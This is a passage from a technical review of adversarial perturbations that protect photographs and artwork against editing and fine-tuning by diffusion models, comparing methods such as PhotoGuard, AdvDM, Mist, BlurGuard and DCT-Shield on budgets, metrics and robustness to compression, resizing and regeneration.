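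| Park and colleagues, faces | 12/255 | 34.6 dB | 4.8/255 | 40% |

Park and colleagues' figure is far below the others. If their budget was really 6/255 on the 0 to 1 scale, the share becomes 79%, in line with the other two tests.

Their random start also suggests a budget of 6/255 rather than 12/255. Uniform random values within ±12/255 have an RMS of 6.9/255, so the attack would have had to shrink the perturbation to finish at 4.8/255. Signed steps usually push pixel values towards their limits instead. Neither argument is proof, since the papers used different surrogates, target images and numbers of steps, but 6/255 is more likely.

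If it is right, the protection reported by Park and colleagues needs only half the apparent budget. The projection loss would make its largest gain between 2/255 and 4/255, instead of between 4/255 and 8/255. The ranking of the attacks in their comparison would not change, because they all had the same budget. But comparing those results with another paper's results at 12/255 on the 0 to 1 scale would be unfair.

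### Faults in printed algorithms

PhotoGuard's pseudocode for both its encoder attack and its diffusion attack contains a faulty line that subtracts the accumulated δ again at every step. With the published step size of 2/255 and budget of 16/255, a pixel value whose gradient kept its sign would move by 72/255 in the first eight steps and by 16/255 in every step after that. It would cross the whole range from black to white within the first 20 of the attack's 200 steps. Salman and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible, so the line is probably a misprint. Adding δ to the clean image at every step avoids the problem.

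AdvDM's main algorithm has no projection, so its 40 steps of 1/255 could move a pixel value by 40/255, five times the budget. The more detailed version in the paper's appendix limits the total change to ε, and an owner should follow that one. Neither version keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. If the software clips out-of-range values only when it saves the file, the published picture will differ from the one the attack optimised, mainly in very bright and very dark areas.

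The same paper's untargeted encoder attack starts from standard normal noise multiplied by ε. About 32% of the values therefore start outside the budget, and the printed update has no projection to bring them back. Drawing the starting values uniformly between −ε and ε would keep them within the budget.

SPIN's pseudocode is safer to copy. At each step it clips δ to the budget, clips the perturbed image to the range from 0 to 1, and then subtracts the clean image to get the new δ. The next step therefore starts from a perturbation that can appear in full in the published image.

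### Rounding and resizing

Large models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by storing fewer digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so adding less than about 0.002 to an exact bfloat16 value in that range changes nothing. The step size of 0.005 that Abdel Magid and colleagues used would still change the pixel, though rounding would alter the size of the change. With a step size that decays to α/100, more than a third of the steps would have no effect on the brightest and darkest pixels. To prevent this, they kept the perturbed image in 32-bit numbers and used bfloat16 only inside the model.

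Ordinary image files cause a similar problem because they store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the attack rounds the picture to these levels after every step, a step of less than half a level disappears, and a step of 0.64 levels becomes a full level. The attack should therefore round only after the last step.

Rounding once at the end does much less harm, since it changes each value by at most half a level and sometimes changes nothing. SPIN, for example, starts from δ = 0 and moves in steps of exactly one level, with a budget of eight. If the original photograph has whole-number levels, so does the perturbed one at every step, and saving it in a lossless format such as PNG preserves the perturbation exactly.

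Park and colleagues stretched each perturbation used to train their generator to fill the whole range of an 8-bit PNG file, then saved it. This made the rounding about 11 times as fine as in a published image for a budget of 12/255, and 21 times as fine for 6/255, although they say the rounding is the same. Storing the data this way therefore did not train the generator to tolerate ordinary rounding, though it may still do so.

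Resizing can do more damage to a perturbation, because shrinking an image to half its width and height makes each new pixel roughly the average of four old ones. If two of them rose by 8/255 and two fell by 8/255, the average change is zero. A perturbation survives resizing better when neighbouring pixels change in the same direction.

This affects owners before any model user gets involved, because attack software often works at a fixed size. Abdel Magid and colleagues, for example, resized and cropped every photograph to 512 × 512 pixels before the attack. An owner who runs such software on a large photograph gets a small protected square. The owner could enlarge δ and add it to the original photograph, but the attack did not optimise that picture, so the owner would have to test it separately.

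### Why equal budgets do not look equal

The budget does not determine how many pixel values change by the full amount, or what pattern the changes form.

In Gu and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3, every attack that limited individual pixel values had a budget of 8/255. PhotoGuard's encoder attack gave a PSNR of 31.7 dB and SPIN gave 35.4 dB. These correspond to RMS perturbations of 6.6/255 and 4.3/255, so PhotoGuard changed the picture about one and a half times as much. SPIN's perturbation was slightly smaller than uniform random noise with the same limit. SPIN's short run may be one reason, since pixel values whose gradients keep changing sign have little time to move far from their starting point.

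PSNR is also an incomplete measure of visibility, because it ignores how the changes are arranged. LPIPS, the distance based on network features, partly accounts for this. A higher PSNR and a lower LPIPS both suggest a less visible perturbation. Abdel Magid and colleagues reported both measures for the full-body photographs they protected against Kontext, all with a budget of 12/255.

| Attack | PSNR | LPIPS |
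|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard's encoder attack | 29.3 dB | 0.115 |
| DeContext | 29.7 dB | 0.424 |
| Copying-as-Defense | 29.8 dB | 0.389 |
| Raising the training loss | 30.1 dB | 0.410 |

PhotoGuard ranks last on PSNR but first on LPIPS, by a wide margin. An owner who looked only at PSNR would conclude that all four perturbations were about equally visible. LPIPS is only a network's approximation of human judgement, so neither score replaces looking at the picture.

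How visible a perturbation is also depends on the image. In Park and colleagues' tests, PhotoGuard's perturbation had almost the same PSNR on faces as on paintings (34.6 and 34.3 dB), but its LPIPS was 0.226 on faces and 0.115 on paintings. Every other attack they tested also had a higher LPIPS on faces, probably because brushwork and texture hide small irregularities that would stand out on smooth skin. A painter may therefore be able to use a larger budget than someone protecting a portrait.

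A fair comparison between attacks should match their visibility as well as their budgets. Abdel Magid and colleagues did this by running each attack at four budgets and plotting edit success against LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference between images. Copying-as-Defense allowed fewer successful edits than the other attacks at a similar LPIPS.

Park and colleagues scaled down their generator's perturbations for this purpose, multiplying them by about 0.83, judging by the change in PSNR. On faces, this lowered LPIPS from 0.244 to 0.191, below that of most older attacks. An owner can scale down a finished PGD perturbation in the same way without running the attack again, but should check that the weaker version still works, because protection may fall faster than visibility.

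## Testing whether the perturbation works and lasts

A perturbation that achieves a good score on the attack's objective may still have no effect on the model user's picture. The owner has to run the edit or the fine-tuning and compare the result with a control to find out.

### A fair comparison

One ruined edit proves little, because editors also ruin clean photographs, and two edits of the same photograph differ when the random seed does. A fair test goes roughly like this:

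1. Make three versions of each photograph: clean, perturbed, and clean with random noise added.
2. Edit all three with the same prompts, seeds and settings, including prompts and seeds that the attack never used.
3. If the test involves processing such as compression, process all three versions in the same way.

Editing the clean image shows how often the edit fails without the perturbation, and editing the noisy image shows how much any small change alters the result. The second comparison is needed because an editor can turn a slightly different input into a different but equally good picture.

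The noise should match the perturbation's RMS as well as its per-pixel limit. Uniform noise within ±8/255 has an RMS of 4.6/255, while PhotoGuard's encoder attack reached 6.6/255 under the same limit in the test by Gu and colleagues. Changing each pixel value by 6.6/255, up or down at random, would be a stricter control.

Processing the clean version matters because processing alone changes the scores. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on unprotected photographs of the same ten people after eight treatments, including no processing. The identity score ranged from 0.389 to 0.437, so a gap of 0.02 between a protected and an unprotected score is very weak evidence that the protection works.

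Test results are uncertain when the sample is small. On FLUX.1 Kontext, 16% of portrait edits succeeded after Copying-as-Defense and 21% after DeContext, with 300 edits for each. If every edit were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 3 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. The edits also come from only 20 portraits, so they aren't fully independent. In a fine-tuning test, the same random variation in training affects every picture from one model, so a test on ten people, with one model each, has only ten independent trials, however many pictures each model generates.

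### What the scores measure

FID compares two sets of pictures by extracting features from both with an image classifier, treating each set of features as a Gaussian, and computing the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the Gaussians, which AtkPDM also uses. FID rises when the sets differ for any reason, including a colour cast that leaves every edit usable. It also tends to be higher for small sets, so comparing scores requires sets of equal size.

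CLIP scores come in two forms. The plain score measures how well a picture matches a text. The directional score measures whether the change from the original photograph to the edit has the same direction as the change from a description of the original to a description of the edit. PickScore also compares a picture with a text, but its developers trained it on about 500,000 human choices between pairs of pictures, so it partly measures which picture people would prefer.

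Face-identity similarity compares two faces by the vectors that a recognition network such as ArcFace computes from them. A low value may mean that the edit shows somebody else or a badly distorted version of the same person. The software must first find a face, so an average over the faces it finds leaves out the pictures where it found none. The identity score that Park and colleagues use counts those pictures too. For their trained generator, the software found no face in 39% of pictures, and the similarity in the rest averaged 0.106.

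Edit success, as judged by a vision-language model, comes closest to what the owner wants to know. But an edit may fail because the editor ignored the instruction, changed the person or left ugly flaws.

### Where the scores disagree

Abdel Magid and colleagues computed four of these scores on the same edits. Lower is better for the owner in every column.

| Test and attack | Edit success | PickScore | CLIP direction | Face similarity |
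|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kontext, portraits** | | | | |
| None | 82.0% | 21.05 | 0.258 | 0.91 |
| DeContext | 21.0% | 21.84 | 0.204 | 0.35 |
| Copying-as-Defense | 16.0% | 18.65 | 0.051 | 0.33 |
| **FIBO Edit, full body** | | | | |
| None | 81.8% | 22.05 | 0.341 | 0.84 |
| PhotoGuard's encoder attack | 81.3% | 21.80 | 0.312 | 0.46 |
| Raising the training loss | 47.6% | 20.62 | 0.209 | 0.46 |

DeContext and Copying-as-Defense protect the portraits about equally well when measured by edit success. However, edits of photographs protected by DeContext get higher PickScores than edits of clean photographs. Both results are believable, because DeContext leaves the editor free to draw what the user asked for with a different person in it. PickScore doesn't compare the edit with the original photograph, so the change of person doesn't lower the score.

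On FIBO Edit, the encoder attack nearly halved face similarity but barely changed edit success, even though the judge was supposed to reject edits that changed the person's identity. The judge may miss changes to a face that fills a small part of a full-body picture, or ArcFace similarity may drop because of damage that wouldn't stop a friend from recognising the person. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but someone who knows the person could tell by looking at the edits. Raising the training loss instead gave the same face similarity but far fewer successful edits, so face similarity can't be used to measure edit success.

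### A test built around one harm

In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) argue that a test should start from the harm the owner fears. They chose edits that undress a person without consent. Earlier inpainting tests mostly keep the person and replace the background, whereas this abuse keeps the face and replaces the body. To avoid harming anyone, they used 648 synthetic pictures of clothed adults.

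They tested four protections against Stable Diffusion 1.5's inpainting model: PhotoGuard's encoder attack, DiffusionGuard, AdvPaint (which uses PGD to disrupt the model's attention layers), and DiffVax (a trained generator). Their main score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means software detected no nudity or exposed skin. The table shows the results when the owner guessed the user's mask exactly and when the user's mask was slightly wider than the guess.

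| Protection | Exact mask | Mask widened by 7 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 0.146 |
| PhotoGuard's encoder attack | 0.328 | 0.174 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.420 | 0.372 |
| AdvPaint | 0.951 | 0.739 |
| DiffVax | 0.641 | 0.159 |

Only AdvPaint gave strong protection without obvious noise in the photograph, and it needed the exact mask. Its score fell to 0.457 when the mask was 15 pixels wider and to 0.283 at 31 pixels.

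Qiwei and colleagues conclude that any mismatch makes every method collapse, which is too strong for the smallest mismatch. Widening the mask that much also made the edits of unprotected pictures more successful, so AdvPaint's lead over no protection grew from 0.46 to 0.59. The results with wider masks support the conclusion better, since all the methods approached the unprotected level. The test may also have put the PGD methods at a disadvantage, because their budget was 16/255 on images scaled from −1 to 1, which could mean only 8/255 on the 0 to 1 scale.

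PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard scored worse than no protection with the exact mask, but they lowered face similarity from 0.60 to about 0.10. Qiwei and colleagues don't count that as success, because the result is still a sexualised picture made from somebody's photograph. Someone who mainly fears being recognised might count it as success.

They also checked whether the usual scores track the harm. Across all the protections and masks, PSNR had a correlation of −0.16 with their main score and structural similarity had −0.18, so each accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Both were computed between the edits of the protected and unprotected pictures. This comparison assumes that the edit of the unprotected picture succeeded, which it often hadn't, and a change in background colour can affect the score more than anything that matters to the person. CLIP similarity did better, at −0.55.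 PickScore reached −0.73, but partly because it tends to favour sexualised pictures, so this result is weak evidence that it would be useful for other kinds of edit.

### Optimising over random processing

All of these tests gave the editor the perturbed picture as the owner saved it. In practice, people compress, shrink and crop pictures, often with no thought of removing anything. An owner can prepare for this by optimising the average loss over random transformations φ:

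maximise the average of L(φ(x + δ)), with no entry of δ larger than ε

At each iteration, the software randomly picks a transformation, applies it to the perturbed image, computes the loss and backpropagates through the transformation to the pixels. Resizing is easy to differentiate, but the rounding in JPEG compression has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the software has to replace it with a smooth approximation or work around it.

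Resizing a picture can cancel a perturbation, as an example with two neighbouring pixel values shows. Suppose the loss rises by 4 for each unit added to the first value and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second, and each value can change by at most 0.03. The best perturbation raises the first and lowers the second, for a gain of 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. If the user shrinks the picture and enlarges it again, both values become their average, so the two changes cancel and the gain is zero. If the owner expects half of all users to do this, the best choice is to raise both values. This gains only 0.09 on the untouched picture, but the gain remains after resizing.

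MetaCloak and the trained generator by Park and colleagues both include random processing in their optimisation. Park and colleagues compared them with other methods on ten people. The table gives the identity score after fine-tuning, and a lower score means better protection. The fourth column shows Park and colleagues' generator when trained without random processing.

| Processing before fine-tuning | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak | Generator, no random processing | Generator |
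|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.321 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| JPEG compression | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.338 | 0.209 | 0.123 |
| Halving the size | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.339 | 0.292 | 0.176 |
| WebP compression | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.404 | 0.362 | 0.221 |
| Slight blur | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.323 | 0.240 | 0.165 |
| Regeneration by an upscaling model | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| Regeneration by an image-to-image model | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.376 | 0.406 | 0.373 |

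PhotoGuard was the strongest of the older methods in this table on untouched photographs, but JPEG compression at an ordinary quality setting cut its advantage over no protection from 0.234 to 0.012. MetaCloak's advantage was only 0.085 before compression and 0.082 after. An owner who tests only untouched photographs would therefore choose the worse method for photographs that a website will compress.

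The generator kept 88% of its lead after JPEG compression. It also worked against WebP compression and blur, which were not in its training. Random processing explains part of this, but the version without it still kept about 69% of its lead after JPEG, so the loss or the generator must contribute too. Unlike in the two-pixel example, random processing also improved protection on untouched photographs. Park and colleagues suspect that the variety keeps the perturbation effective as the user's weights move away from the surrogate's.

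### Perturbing JPEG's own numbers

*DCT-Shield* (Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) avoids the rounding problem by changing what PGD optimises. JPEG splits a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 coefficients, one for each wave pattern, from coarse to fine. It divides each coefficient by a step from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are larger for fine patterns, which people notice less, and at lower quality settings.

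Suppose a coefficient is 37 and its step is 10. JPEG stores 4, which decodes to 40. If a pixel-space perturbation moves the coefficient to 41, JPEG still stores 4, so compression erases the perturbation. DCT-Shield instead changes the stored 4 to 5, which decodes to 50. If somebody later compresses the picture with a step of 5, the clean version stays at 40 and the perturbed one at 50. With a step of 25, both become 50, so the perturbation is lost.

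The attack therefore runs as follows:

1. Compress the photograph at a chosen quality and keep the rounded coefficients.
2. Add δ to them, with a budget of one whole level, and decode the result to pixels.
3. Encode those pixels with the surrogate's autoencoder and compute the length of the latent.
4. Use PGD to change δ so that the latent becomes shorter.

The rounding happens before δ is applied, so the gradient does not have to pass through it. The owner can save the finished picture in any format. A lower quality in the first step makes the perturbation survive stronger compression but also makes it easier to see.

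Bala and colleagues tested DCT-Shield on 150 images with InstructPix2Pix, comparing it with older attacks that had a budget of 16/255. When the perturbed images weren't processed before editing, DCT-Shield changed the edits about as much as the best older attack (LPIPS of 0.684, compared with 0.679 for PhotoGuard). Its perturbed images scored slightly better on LPIPS and slightly worse on PSNR, and people rated them a little higher. After JPEG compression at qualities from 65 to 95, a version that changes only brightness kept more of its effect on the edits than the older attacks did.

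DCT-Shield also outperformed the other attacks after cropping and resizing. But Bala and colleagues compared edits of the cropped images with edits of the original, uncropped photograph. Cropping shifts everything in the frame, so even an unprotected photograph would appear to have changed. The ranking of the attacks is still informative, but the size of the scores is a poor measure of how much protection survived.

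### Blurring the perturbation

In the two-pixel example, the smoother perturbation survived resizing. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) designs perturbations to be smooth. In natural photographs, patterns get steadily weaker as they get finer. Ordinary PGD perturbations add too much fine detail, which software can detect by analysing the picture by frequency, even if people can't see it. Kim and colleagues argue that this makes the perturbations easy to remove.

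BlurGuard applies a Gaussian blur to δ before adding it to the photograph. A segmentation model divides the photograph into regions such as sky, skin and grass, and each region gets its own amount of blur. BlurGuard sets these amounts to keep the perturbed picture's frequencies close to the original's, then holds them fixed while it runs PGD on δ. The loss combines PhotoGuard's encoder loss with a penalty on the largest remaining difference in frequencies. The blur replaces each value of δ with a weighted average of its neighbours, so no value can exceed the budget afterwards.

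The test on 80 pictures used image-to-image editing with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Kim and colleagues tried seven kinds of processing on each picture and used the result from the one that left the least protection. The table gives the FID between edits of the protected and original pictures, where higher values mean better protection.

| Attack | Before processing | After the worst processing | Share kept |
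|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |
| Lowering the denoising loss | 189 | 91 | 48% |
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |

BlurGuard keeps 93% of its FID, but its FID before processing is the lowest. After the worst processing, its FID is only 10% higher than AdvDM's, and on unprocessed pictures AdvDM's is more than twice as high as BlurGuard's. An owner who expects most people to use the file as it is would be better off with AdvDM.

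The percentages also treat an FID of zero as no protection, although random noise would give a higher value. This makes little difference here. A weak variant of BlurGuard scored only 28.6 after processing, so the true baseline is probably no higher than that. Subtracting 28.6 from every score would still leave BlurGuard with about 90% of its effect and AdvDM with about 31%.

Combining BlurGuard with Mist's loss gave a better result. The FID after the worst processing was 137.9, compared with 91.0 for Mist alone, and the photographs looked slightly closer to the originals. Adapting the blur also helped. With PhotoGuard's loss, a fixed blur for the whole picture gave an FID of at most 94.0.

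### Regeneration by a large model

Regeneration means passing the protected picture through a large image model that redraws it. In the identity scores above, regeneration left every protected set close to the unprotected one. After the upscaling model, all the methods Park and colleagues tested scored between 0.404 and 0.413, and unprotected photographs scored 0.408. Park and colleagues expect a generator could include such models in its training, but they haven't tried it.

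Hönig and colleagues had found much the same for artistic style in 2024. They used Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth to protect pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they processed 18 protected pictures, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them and generated pictures from ten prompts. Online workers compared each result with one from a model trained on unprotected work. Five workers per pair chose the better picture, and in a separate study five chose the one closer to the artist's style.

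Workers would choose the picture made from protected work 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly. After an upscaling model regenerated the protected work, the median rate across artists was above 40% for each of the three tools. The average was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones, so the loss of protection does not depend on the model already knowing the artist. These figures are slightly below 50%, so a little protection may survive, but hardly enough to stop a forger.

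Workers preferred 30% of the pictures made from Glaze-protected work, even with the standard fine-tuning script and no processing. The figures in Glaze's original evaluation imply a rate of at most 10%.

Hönig and colleagues also let the forger choose the best of four kinds of processing for every picture, and the results beat training on unprotected work for all three tools. This comparison favors the forger, because the unprotected model had only one attempt. If all attempts were equally good, the best of four would beat a single one about 80% of the time. But a real forger can also make several attempts and choose the best.

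The results varied greatly between artists. Some of the apparent protection didn't come from the tools, since the model often failed to capture those artists' styles from unprotected work too. An artist can't easily tell which group they belong to. The study also relied on the judgment of ordinary online workers, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Non-artists' opinions are still relevant to an artist worried about losing customers.

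Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, broadened the test to eight case studies covering six protection schemes, including Mist, several watermarks and a defence against face manipulation. General-purpose image-to-image models removed the protection without being adapted to each scheme. They also did better than specialised removal methods in the four cases where the two were compared. Larger and newer models removed more, so the problem is likely to grow as image models improve. For some cases, the paper reports the best of eight variants, which somewhat favours the person removing the protection.

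Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make perturbations survive regeneration by including the regenerating model in the optimisation of two protection schemes, but both attempts failed. They recommend working with low frequencies instead, as BlurGuard does, because a watermark built that way looked promising in their tests. However, a very slight crop destroyed the same watermark, so a perturbation that survives one kind of processing may not survive another.

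Copying-as-Defense has the strongest results on Kontext, but Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test whether it survives any processing, so there is no evidence of how long the protection lasts.

### When the user has a different model

Even if nobody alters a perturbed image, someone may use it with a model other than the surrogate. Park and colleagues computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned three models on the protected faces. The table gives the identity scores.

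| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.662 |
| CAAT | 0.334 | 0.364 | 0.685 |
| AdvDM | 0.343 | 0.367 | 0.696 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.693 |
| ACE | 0.224 | 0.313 | 0.701 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.191 | 0.687 |
| Trained generator | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.461 |

The protection carried over well to Stable Diffusion 2.1. On SDXL, every older method scored above the unprotected level. The generator still lowered the score, but by 30% instead of 83%. SDXL has a different autoencoder, text encoders and noise predictor, so the test can't show which change matters most. SDXL came out in 2023, the same year as PhotoGuard and AdvDM, so even that year, a photograph protected with either method could have had no protection against SDXL.

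### Is it enough to raise the cost?

Salman and colleagues wanted only to make malicious editing harder. By that standard, a protection that people can remove can still be useful, depending on how much work it takes to remove and how many people will bother.

Most of the older methods are easy to defeat. JPEG compression removes nearly all of PhotoGuard's effect against fine-tuning, and many websites compress uploads automatically, so the user may not have to do anything. Regeneration takes an extra step, but Pleimling and colleagues consider it easy for people with little skill. It also has little effect on quality. Unprotected faces had an identity score of 0.406 without processing, and 0.408 and 0.389 after the two kinds of regeneration. The argument is stronger for methods that survive ordinary compression, such as the trained generator, because they would stop careless users, and only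 someone who suspected a perturbation would get round them.

Hönig and colleagues object that a weak protection can leave an artist worse off than none, because it slightly degrades the published work and an artist who trusts it may publish pictures they would otherwise have kept private. The objection is stronger when the protection changes the owner's decision to publish. Someone who would have posted a holiday photograph anyway loses only some computing time and a little image quality, but an artist who releases a portfolio because of the protection takes a risk that the evidence does not justify.

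If developers supported the protection, as Salman and colleagues proposed, they could make sure that new models still respond to old perturbations, which would address the failure on SDXL. This would not help when processing removes the perturbation before the picture reaches the model, or when people run and modify models on their own computers. A cooperating developer could more simply check for a watermark and refuse the edit, but Pleimling and colleagues removed watermarks with the same general-purpose models that defeated Mist.
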